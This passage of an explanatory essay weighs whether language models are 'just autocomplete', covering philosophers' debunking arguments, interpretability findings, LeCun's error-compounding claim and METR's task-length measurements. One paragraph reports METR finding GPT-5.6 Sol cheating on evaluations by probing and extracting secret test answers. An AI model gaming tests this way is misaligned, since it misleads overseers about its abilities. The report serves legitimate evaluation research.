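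Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and one chip can handle several conversations at once. A more promising candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which runs on many computers around the world but is still one cart. But some products switch between models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. According to Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*,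 he draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this account is mostly about the mechanics and avoids the more interesting question of experience. But the claim about memory depends on the mechanics. A thread has access to everything in its context and nothing from any other conversation, unless the software passes notes between them. If Chalmers is right, "it has no persistent memory" is largely true of the thing a user talks to, even though the weights and the product both have lasting memory.

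The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even through one conversation. In his view, only the transcript and the similar weights that process it connect each step to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network carries much more than words from one token to the next. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, predicting the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. A computer with the same weights could rebuild all of this from the transcript, whereas nobody could rebuild a cat's state of mind from a record of what it had seen and heard that morning.

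There may be no single right answer. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including the instance, the model and the persona. Someone who says that AI is dumber than a cat doesn't have to settle which boundary is right, but does have to say which of these they are comparing with a cat.

Saying that a chatbot is "only playing a role" can also play down what AI can do, and Shanahan and colleagues warned against taking too much comfort from it. If a chatbot can only write text, there is a real difference between playing a swindler and being one. But if it can also send email or use a bank account, they point out, its victims lose real money whether or not it is only playing a role.

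## Does predicting the next word rule out understanding?

People who call a chatbot autocomplete usually want to conclude that it doesn't understand what it writes, and often that it can't reason either. The description doesn't get them there by itself. They need an argument something like this:

1. Engineers trained the system to predict the next token, and it writes its answers one token at a time.
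2. That fact fully explains the answers, so there is no need to bring in understanding.
3. If there is no need to bring in understanding, the answers give us no reason to think that the system understands.

Few people dispute that engineers train language models to predict the next word, although assistants also go through later training of a different kind. An answer is no evidence of understanding if something else explains it completely. Most of the disagreement is about whether next-word prediction does explain it completely, as people claim when they call a model "just autocomplete". Even if it does, this shows only a lack of evidence for understanding, which isn't enough to conclude that the system doesn't understand.

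"Understanding" has no agreed definition, but most people in this dispute mean something fairly modest by it, such as keeping track of who did what to whom and working out what follows. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question, and the autocomplete argument is stronger there.

### Counting words and combining features

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that people who call AI "fancy autocomplete" have an outdated idea of autocomplete. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports a talk in which Hinton gave the example of "fish and". An old system would look through its text, find that "chips" often came next, and predict "chips".

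A system like that is a table of counts, and it has no counts for most long sequences of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word sequences, several times LeCun's figure for nearly all the public text on the internet, and about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences. Most of these are gibberish, but most of the long sentences people write are new too, so the table has no entry for them and the system can only fall back on the last word or two.

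A neural network turns each word into a set of features. "Lion" and "tiger" share features such as large, carnivorous and feline. The features of the words in the context interact through many layers to predict the features of the next word. The network can therefore make sensible predictions in a new sentence about a tiger if it has learned from similar ones about lions. Hinton built a tiny model of this kind in 1985, with about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, which predicted the next word in a three-word string. He meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean.

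This is a good reason not to think of a chatbot as a bigger version of an old phone keyboard. But Hinton goes further and says that turning words into features, letting those features interact and predicting the next word's features "is understanding". By that definition his 1985 model understood its 100 examples, and a sceptic could fairly object that he has settled the question by how he defines understanding.

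### Does good prediction force a system to understand?

Hinton gave a better argument to Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker (Rothman, 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*). He said that you can only be really good at predicting the next word if you understand what is being said, so by training a system to be really good at it, "you're actually forcing it to understand".

A riddle that Hinton gave GPT-4 on the television programme 60 Minutes illustrates his point. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants to know what to do so that every room is white in two years' time. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. Anything that reliably predicts "blue" in a correct answer must somehow account for the fading paint and the deadline. Text is full of places where the next word depends on working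 something out, and training penalises the model for each one it gets wrong.

The weak point is Hinton's claim that understanding is "the only way" to predict well. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog asked how Hinton knows this, adding that someone could equally assume that ChatGPT doesn't understand, note that it predicts very well, and conclude that understanding isn't the only way. Hinton's claim is most convincing for a perfect predictor. Real models are imperfect, and may predict well without understanding, much as a student can get a decent exam mark by memorising last year's answers.

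Gelman's own objection, in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, is about people. In research meetings he often does something like autocomplete, when a colleague's problem reminds him of a story or a method and he passes it on. This is useful, but it feels different from stopping to concentrate and reason step by step. He compares the two to jogging and running. He can say a lot of sensible things while only half understanding the problem, so he doesn't think good prediction requires understanding. He says he isn't arguing that AI can't think.

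Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter, who has worked on language processing, replied that a system can't hold a conversation, or even use pronouns properly, without representing who did what to whom. He also described Herbert Simon's theory that people who practise a chain of logical steps eventually compress it into a quick association. On that theory, Gelman's shallow remarks draw on years of careful reasoning. Another reader pointed out that two kinds of thinking can feel different without being different. Gelman is probably right that quick association and careful reasoning are different, but that doesn't settle which one a given model is doing. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which looks more like careful reasoning than quick association.

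Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, disputes Hinton's premise in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He says that with a large enough database, you could predict the next word fairly well by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came after it. He says he could do this with Ancient Greek without understanding any Greek, though he admits that language models aren't just looking things up. His example refutes the claim that all prediction requires understanding, but Hinton was talking about very good prediction, and Marcus claims only that his method would do a "half decent job".

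Marcus also argues from chatbots' mistakes. In 2023 he complained that they said two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks, and that they could learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Pfeiffer but not infer that her son is Tom Cruise. His later reply, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, adds that the same behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. Marcus allows that models may have some shallow understanding, but says their errors show that it isn't deep.

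An old experiment illustrates what Marcus thinks is missing. Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* describes how, in the 1990s, he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary. They could repeat some even numbers they had never seen, but they systematically failed on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so the networks had never seen a 1 in the last place. A person would have grasped the rule "give back the same number", but the networks had learned something that matched the rule only on numbers like those in training. Marcus thinks that large language models have the same problem, which researchers can test by giving them unfamiliar tasks.

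### Two ways to debunk a mind

Philosophers have looked at whether these arguments work in general. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) divides them into a robustness strategy and an etiological strategy, which is about causes. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which sells language models.

Marcus's argument from mistakes uses the robustness strategy. If a model has some ability, it should do well on any task for which that ability is enough. If it fails one of those tasks, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Teachers would likewise doubt that a pupil understood arithmetic if the pupil did brilliantly in one teacher's tests and no better than chance in everyone else's.

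Grzankowski and colleagues accept the strategy in principle but think it's hard to apply, because a system can have an ability and still fail for some other reason. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, probably more because of how they receive the word than how they reason. It's split into a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of separate letters.

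People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they often say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A boy and his father are in a car crash that kills the father, and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models have also given that answer to a version in which the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues think that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly, and nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

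These are fair points, but someone could use them to explain away any failure. The explanation of the strawberry mistake is convincing because it leads to a prediction, that models should do better when the letters arrive separately. Explanations that don't lead to predictions shouldn't count for much. How often a model fails also matters, since a person who misses the trick about Moses will usually see it once somebody points it out.

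The "just autocomplete" argument uses the etiological strategy, which appeals to how engineers made the system or how it runs, rather than to its mistakes. Some people who make the argument claim that we can explain what the model does without assuming it understands anything. Others claim that a system with the wrong history can't understand anything. Bender and colleagues made the second kind of claim when they wrote that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

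According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an argument that understanding is unnecessary has to pass two tests. The first, which they call Competition, is that accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the one that mentions understanding. "It's predicting the next token" usually fails this test. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing the neurons that moved her arm, and it is still true that she thought it would rain. A critic who uses the argument only against machines has to explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in a computer but not in a brain.

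Arguing from how a model was trained has a similar difficulty. Suppose a model has to predict the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". That task is also a small exercise in logic. So training a model to predict the next word doesn't rule out that it learned some logic along the way, though it may not have.

The second test is Better Explanation. If two explanations do compete, the debunking one has to be better overall, and being simpler isn't enough. To test whether children can follow what other people believe, psychologists tell them a story in which Sally hides a marble and leaves, and Anne moves it. The child has to say where Sally will look. If a model gets this right because it can keep track of beliefs, it should also do well on quite different stories about mistaken people. If it is matching superficial patterns, small changes to the story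 should make it fail. "It predicts the next token" is consistent with either result, so it can't help us predict which we'll see.

People who say "just autocomplete" often mean that the model matches superficial patterns, which is a better claim because evidence could show it to be false.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply less convincingly to the claim that language models have the wrong history. They say a model might well learn to represent what people think and intend, especially in later training based on human preferences. They are right that Bender and colleagues didn't prove this never happens, but saying that it might well happen isn't evidence that it does.

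### What the word "just" leaves out

Anyone who says that a model is just a next-token predictor has to explain why they describe it in terms of tokens and not something more basic. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that at a lower level the system only does arithmetic, so a critic could call it "just a number cruncher" and deny that it deals with words. They think that description goes too far because engineers adjusted the weights to make the system predict words, so predicting words is part of what it is for. But engineers then adjusted the weights of assistants again to make them answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning assistants are for those things too.

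They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children liked playing with it, so the manufacturer added colours and moulds and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company changed the formula to suit them, so the three philosophers say it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh.

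This is a reasonable argument about purpose, but it has little bearing on understanding. WD-40 loosens stiff hinges, whatever its makers had in mind. Likewise, a base model could understand a good deal while being "just" a predictor in this sense, and an assistant trained to give advice can still be bad at it.

They also make a more useful argument. Suppose engineers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first can tell you who pitched well in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. To explain the difference, we have to describe what each model has learned.

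Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the autocomplete argument confuses what shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, a model that learned arithmetic through next-token prediction doesn't have to do arithmetic by working out which pieces of words tend to appear together.

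The comparison with natural selection shows that a process with a simple goal can produce thinking. It doesn't show that such a process has done so in any particular case, since natural selection also produced oysters, which don't think. To find out what training has produced in a language model, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

### Looking inside the network

Alexander's own example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a model decides where to end a line. Anthropic researchers studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku on text with lines of a fixed width, like a typed page. Ending lines correctly is harder than it sounds, because the model receives tokens and isn't given their lengths. Suppose a line holds 60 characters and the current one has 54. If the next word is "kitchen", a space and seven letters would bring the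 line to 62, so the model should start a new one. To get this right, it needs the length of each token so far, their total, the width of the line and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the network does keep a count of the characters. Alexander gives what he calls a half-hearted explanation of how. The network uses about six dimensions, and the counts lie along a curve that winds through them. Using a separate feature for every possible count would take 100 features for a line of 100 characters, and networks can't handle the fine differences needed to store the count as a single number that rises along the line. Attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, then twist the curve to work out how much room is left.

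A table of which words usually follow which would be little help with this task, because the right place to end a line depends on the width of the page. The network is clearly calculating something, but an old typewriter also rings a bell near the end of the line, and nobody thinks it understands the letter being typed. The study is good evidence that models do more than look up common phrases, but weak evidence that they understand what the phrases mean.

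*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a later paper from the machine learning conference ICML, shows how such a mechanism arises in a small model that learned to predict line breaks in artificial text. The curve for counting characters appeared at about the time when the predictions became accurate. Early in training, removing the part of the network's activity that holds the count had no effect, but removing it began to matter as the curve formed. This is a small-scale example of what Hinton describes, because the training rewarded only correct predictions and the network developed a way to count because counting helped it make them.

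Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for Claude's line-break mechanism in open models from several other companies. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it handles line breaks, so Claude having the mechanism doesn't mean that every large model has it.

Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what people mean by thinking ahead. It is the source of the "rabbit" and "habit" result. It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has rhyming words ready before it starts a line, and that these words then shape the whole line so that it can arrive at the rhyme naturally. Keyboard autocomplete offers only the next word, without preparing one for later in the line. A blogger's review of the paper suggests that ordinary association probably helped too, because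 the first line mentions a carrot, and carrots go with rabbits. That seems right, and it means that planning and association can both contribute to the same line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes a simple piece of reasoning, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step where the network represents Texas, and they could manipulate that step. The model could have answered without this step, by memorising that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". It is true both that the model wrote "Austin" because it predicts the next token and that it first worked out which state Dallas is in.

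These results show that a model can work this way, but not how often it does. The researchers chose simple tasks, and Anthropic says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Anthropic also benefits if its models seem sophisticated, which is another reason to value tests on open models.

### A theorem about looking one word ahead

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that training a model to predict one word at a time can teach it to write coherent passages. A December 2025 theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) addresses this doubt. It concerns tests that try to tell a model's writing from its training text by looking at a stretch of *k* tokens. A test gives each stretch a 1 or a 0. For example, it might give a 1 to a line of algebra that contains a mistake. The test's advantage is the difference between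 how often it gives a 1 to the model's text and to real text. If it gives a 1 to 12 per cent of the model's continuations and 2 per cent of the real ones, its advantage is 0.10.

The proof works roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a test has an advantage of *α* over a model. We can then improve the model by making the stretches that the test flags less likely. To do this, we multiply their probability by *e*^(−*α*) and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Cao and Vempala prove that this lowers the average next-token penalty by at least *α*²/4*k*.
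2. If the test is itself a small neural network, we can build it into the model, which becomes only slightly larger.
3. Now suppose that we train the best possible model of one size, and then the best possible model of a slightly larger size. If the penalty falls by less than *ε*²/4*k*, no small test can have an advantage greater than *ε* over the first model. If there were such a test, the larger model could have included it and done better.

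For *k* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, the penalty would have to fall by less than 0.00025. Engineers don't need to know what the tests are, because lowering the next-token penalty is enough to improve the model's longer passages. The model has to grow as the stretch gets longer, but its size doesn't depend on the length of the whole document.

This theorem is a strong answer to the idea that predicting one word at a time can teach only short-range patterns, but it is weaker evidence about actual chatbots. It covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a working memory forward, while today's language models use transformers. It also assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The network can be fairly small, but it may need an enormous amount of time. For *k* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, and taking the unstated constant in the formula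 to be 1, the upper bound on that time has about 4,000 digits. A real network might need far less, but a guarantee that loose has no practical use.

Cao and Vempala say their result addresses the way errors build up in long texts, which LeCun has used as an argument against language models. It addresses this only partly, because each stretch of text in their definition continues a piece of real text, while a chatbot that has written three pages is continuing its own text, including any mistakes.

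The theorem also compares the model only with its training text, so a model that matches the text will repeat any mistakes people made in it. Marcus's networks might have passed every such test on even numbers but would still have failed on odd ones.

Cao and Vempala themselves give an example of something that left-to-right prediction can't do, using the text "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". It's easy to write many sentences like this by choosing the primes first, multiplying them and putting the product before them. But a model that writes from left to right gets the product first and has to find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers. So some text is easy to produce but very hard to predict, however well the predictor understands what it means.

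### What the autocomplete image gets right

The debunking argument works best for reports of feelings. People have written a great deal about being lonely, frightened or in pain, and a model that learned from their writing will produce similar sentences when they fit the context. This explains the sentences without assuming that the model has feelings. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues agree that here the explanation from training plausibly does compete with the explanation that the model has feelings. Marcus gives the example of LaMDA, a Google model that said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, although it had no friends or family.

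This means we learn very little from the model's statements about whether it has feelings, but it doesn't prove that the model has none. We would also learn little from an expert who would make the same claim whether or not it was true. The same goes for a chatbot's denials of having feelings, if its makers trained it to produce them.

Reports of feelings differ from answers to riddles because a correct answer to a new riddle has to fit its facts, and a system that can't work them out will usually get it wrong. A report of loneliness doesn't have to fit anything we can check. Grzankowski and colleagues also separate states that need relatively little, such as beliefs in the sense of stored information that guides what a system does, from conscious experience, which probably needs much more. They think it's reasonable to say, cautiously, that language models have the first kind of state, but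 they are much more doubtful about conscious experience.

The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a similar position in *When it Comes to AI*. He accepts that a network can contain an impressive amount of understanding, but says that it can't want anything, plan, learn, or carry on thinking between replies. He goes too far about planning, as the rhymes show. The rest fairly describes a trained network on its own, though an agent that keeps notes and works in a loop does have something like ongoing activity.

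The image also accurately describes some of the text that models produce. Hinton has called it "nonsense" to say that language models store text and stitch it together. Models do store only weights, but Marcus points to the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which included a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long stretches of articles from a short prompt. When a model does that, its training text fully explains the output, so a well-written paragraph is no evidence that the model understood the subject.

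The debunkers deserve more credit than Grzankowski and colleagues give them, because knowing what a model learned from can help predict its mistakes. In almost every copy of the surgeon riddle on the internet, the answer is the mother, so it isn't surprising that models gave that answer when it no longer fitted. Pages presumably mention Mary Pfeiffer because of her famous son, so a model has had plenty of practice going from his name to hers and very little going the other way.

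## How have the claims about reasoning, planning and invention held up?

LeCun has also made claims about language models that are specific enough to check. In 2023 and early 2024 he said that their errors accumulate until long answers are bound to go wrong, that they can barely reason or plan, and that they can't invent anything. He expected bigger models to have the same trouble with errors and planning, so newer models are a fair test of those claims. He limited the claim about invention to "at least today", so it is fairer to test it against the models that existed in February 2024.

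### Do errors pile up?

In the slides for his Harvard lecture of March 2024, LeCun wrote that language models that work token by token are "doomed" because their errors accumulate. By his formula, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability *P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance that any one token makes the answer wrong. If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being correct. LeCun had been making this argument since 2023. He accepted that training could make *e* smaller, but he thought only "a major redesign" would fix the problem.

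The algebra is right, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the model never recovers from them, and that every token is equally likely to be wrong.

Independence means that one wrong token makes the next no more likely to be wrong. Real errors tend to come in runs, because a model that gives the wrong year for a battle will probably get the general's age wrong too. This makes the formula too gloomy. With *e* = 0.001, a 5,000-token answer contains five wrong tokens on average. If they always came in runs of 50, only about one answer in ten would contain a run, and about 90 per cent of answers would have no errors at all. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according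 to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that errors are equally likely at every token. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, mostly factual claims, logical words and changes of topic. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest, so the model rarely gets them wrong. On that account, a 5,000-token answer has about 450 chances to go wrong, and with an error rate of 0.001 on each, it would be right 64 per cent of the time.

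But this works only if the important tokens have the same low error rate as the average token. If the average over all 5,000 is 0.001 and every error falls on an important token, the error rate on those is about 0.011 and the chance of a correct answer drops back to 0.7 per cent, so concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't help. It would help if important tokens became rarer as texts got longer, as they might if a long report depends on hardly more decisions than a short one. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that this happens, but they admit that their model is a synthesis of other people's results and that they haven't fitted it to data.

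The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose that, at each token, a model on the right track goes wrong with probability *e* and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability *r*. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). If *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.02, a mistake lasts 50 tokens on average and that chance is about 95 per cent. LeCun's formula, with the same *e*, gave 0.7 per cent.

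Models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* thought this was already enough to refute LeCun. Miranda is more careful, and proposes testing which formula fits the success rates of real systems, especially those in which a program checks each step and sends the model back when a step fails.

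A model may not recover from a mistake, because the mistake stays in the text it reads and can mislead it later. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this in an earlier generation of language models and found that accumulated errors could grow almost as fast as the square of the text's length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the effect, in which the failure rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t*−1), where *q* is the rate with no earlier mistakes and *c* is the influence of earlier ones. If *c* were 0.01, a model would be 2.7 times as likely to fail at the hundredth step as at the first, which is worse than LeCun's constant rate. Nobody has measured *c* for that formula, though, and the same model can have a high *c* on one task and recover easily on another. The best evidence on whether recovery outweighs the buildup of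 errors is how models do on long tasks.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured this since 2025. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It sets AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success for each length of task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length, in human working time, at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long the agent works. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

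In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. That is at least 270 times the horizon of GPT-4 from about three years earlier.

LeCun's formula allows this, since a small enough *e* can get a model through a text of any length. To conclude that the models are doomed, he needed a reason why *e* can't keep falling, or why no model can learn to repair its mistakes. For an agent to have an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens without a fatal error, *e* would have to be about one in 144,000. Models now either make errors that rarely or make more of them and recover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper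 in which METR introduced the measure, attributes the longer horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes".

LeCun's formula correctly implies that agents fail more often as tasks get longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's success rate at 80 per cent on 4-hour tasks and 50 per cent on 16-hour tasks. Under the formula, an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, so one that succeeded 80 per cent of the time at 4 hours would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time at 16. Success therefore falls a little more gently with length than the formula predicts, and agents can now do much longer tasks than before at any given success rate.

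The failures also seem to have a different cause from the one he gave. If agents failed because of random slips, the same agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Many failures therefore happen because the agent can't do some part of the task, and writing more carefully wouldn't prevent them.

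LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. By then, METR's figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

METR's numbers have weaknesses too. In January it had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. It says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. An 80 per cent success rate is low for many purposes, since an agent with that rate would complete ten such tasks in a row about 11 per cent of the time.

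Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Finding loopholes takes some skill, though not the skill the tasks were meant to measure.

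METR replaced its old measurements with a larger set in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

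### Can the models reason and plan?

LeCun (2023) wrote on X in October that language models have "very limited reasoning and planning abilities", and that making them bigger and training them on more data wouldn't fix this. Five months later, in his Harvard slides, he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models weren't good at. He also listed using tools such as search engines and calculators, which agents now do routinely.

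One of those slides cited PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. Many of its problems involve coloured blocks on a table. The model must write a series of moves that turns one arrangement into another, picking up one block at a time, and a program checks whether the moves work. GPT-4 solved about a third of these in 2023. The researchers then replaced words in the same problems with unrelated ones, so that "pick up" became "attack". The logic hadn't changed, but GPT-4 solved almost none of them. That was good evidence for LeCun's view, because a system that can plan should solve the problems whatever the moves are called.

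In September 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 per cent of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves. A year later Augusto Corrêa and colleagues, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known program written for planning. GPT-5 still did worse on disguised problems, but its results fell by less than those of earlier models.

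So LeCun's description was fair when he gave it. His forecast is harder to judge, because the companies didn't only make the models bigger. They also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them write thousands of tokens before answering. Even in 2023, changing how a model was used could matter more than changing the model. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment with a game in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4's success rate rose from 4 to 74 per cent when a program let it explore several lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones.

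LeCun had partly foreseen this. bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes from that May, records him as saying that a planner on top of the language model, or a chain of thought, could solve the problem. If the notes are accurate, the newer models are close to a solution he thought possible. But they still write one token after another, which he has continued to call a fatal flaw.

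The best-known argument that newer models only seem to reason came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

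The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles but outperformed them on moderately hard ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the reasoning models failed completely. Near that point they began to write less, and giving them the method in advance didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason that they can apply to harder versions of the same problem.

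Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. He pointed out that the models had scored zero on some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the longest Hanoi answers couldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that the models could write a short program to print the moves when he asked for that instead. Lawsen later said that he had begun the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objection about the impossible puzzles holds.

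The output limit explains the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles but not those at 10 disks, where the models had room to write out all 1,023 moves. LeCun's formula explains the 10-disk failures better. Apple counted a solution as correct only if every move was right, and a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete all 1,023 only 36 per cent of the time. Most people would do no better if they had to write out a thousand moves without a board. The puzzle doesn't separate knowing the method from carrying it out at length without a mistake, and the programs suggest that the models knew the method. Apple's result is still a good reason not to trust a model with a long mechanical task when it has no tool for the task and no way to check its work.

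ARC-AGI-2 is a better test of reasoning about something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help much. François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0 per cent. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 92.5 per cent. In 2025 a sceptic could cite ARC-AGI-2 as proof that models did well only on problems like those in their training, but the test no longer supports that claim.

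Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the aim by trial and error. The best model scored under 1 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's neutral set-up and 99.9 per cent with a layer of software that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

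Both numbers are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, while the higher one is better for judging LeCun's claim, if he means that nobody can build a reasoning system from a language model. With the extra software, Astra also needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The ARC Prize Foundation adds that the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system could cope with the open-ended real world.

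Newer tests of office work show that this ability is still uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the company's own figures. On questions that require finding the right numbers in real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 per cent correctly on all five attempts. It got more than a third wrong at least once, which is a serious drawback if nobody checks the answers.

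### Can they invent anything?

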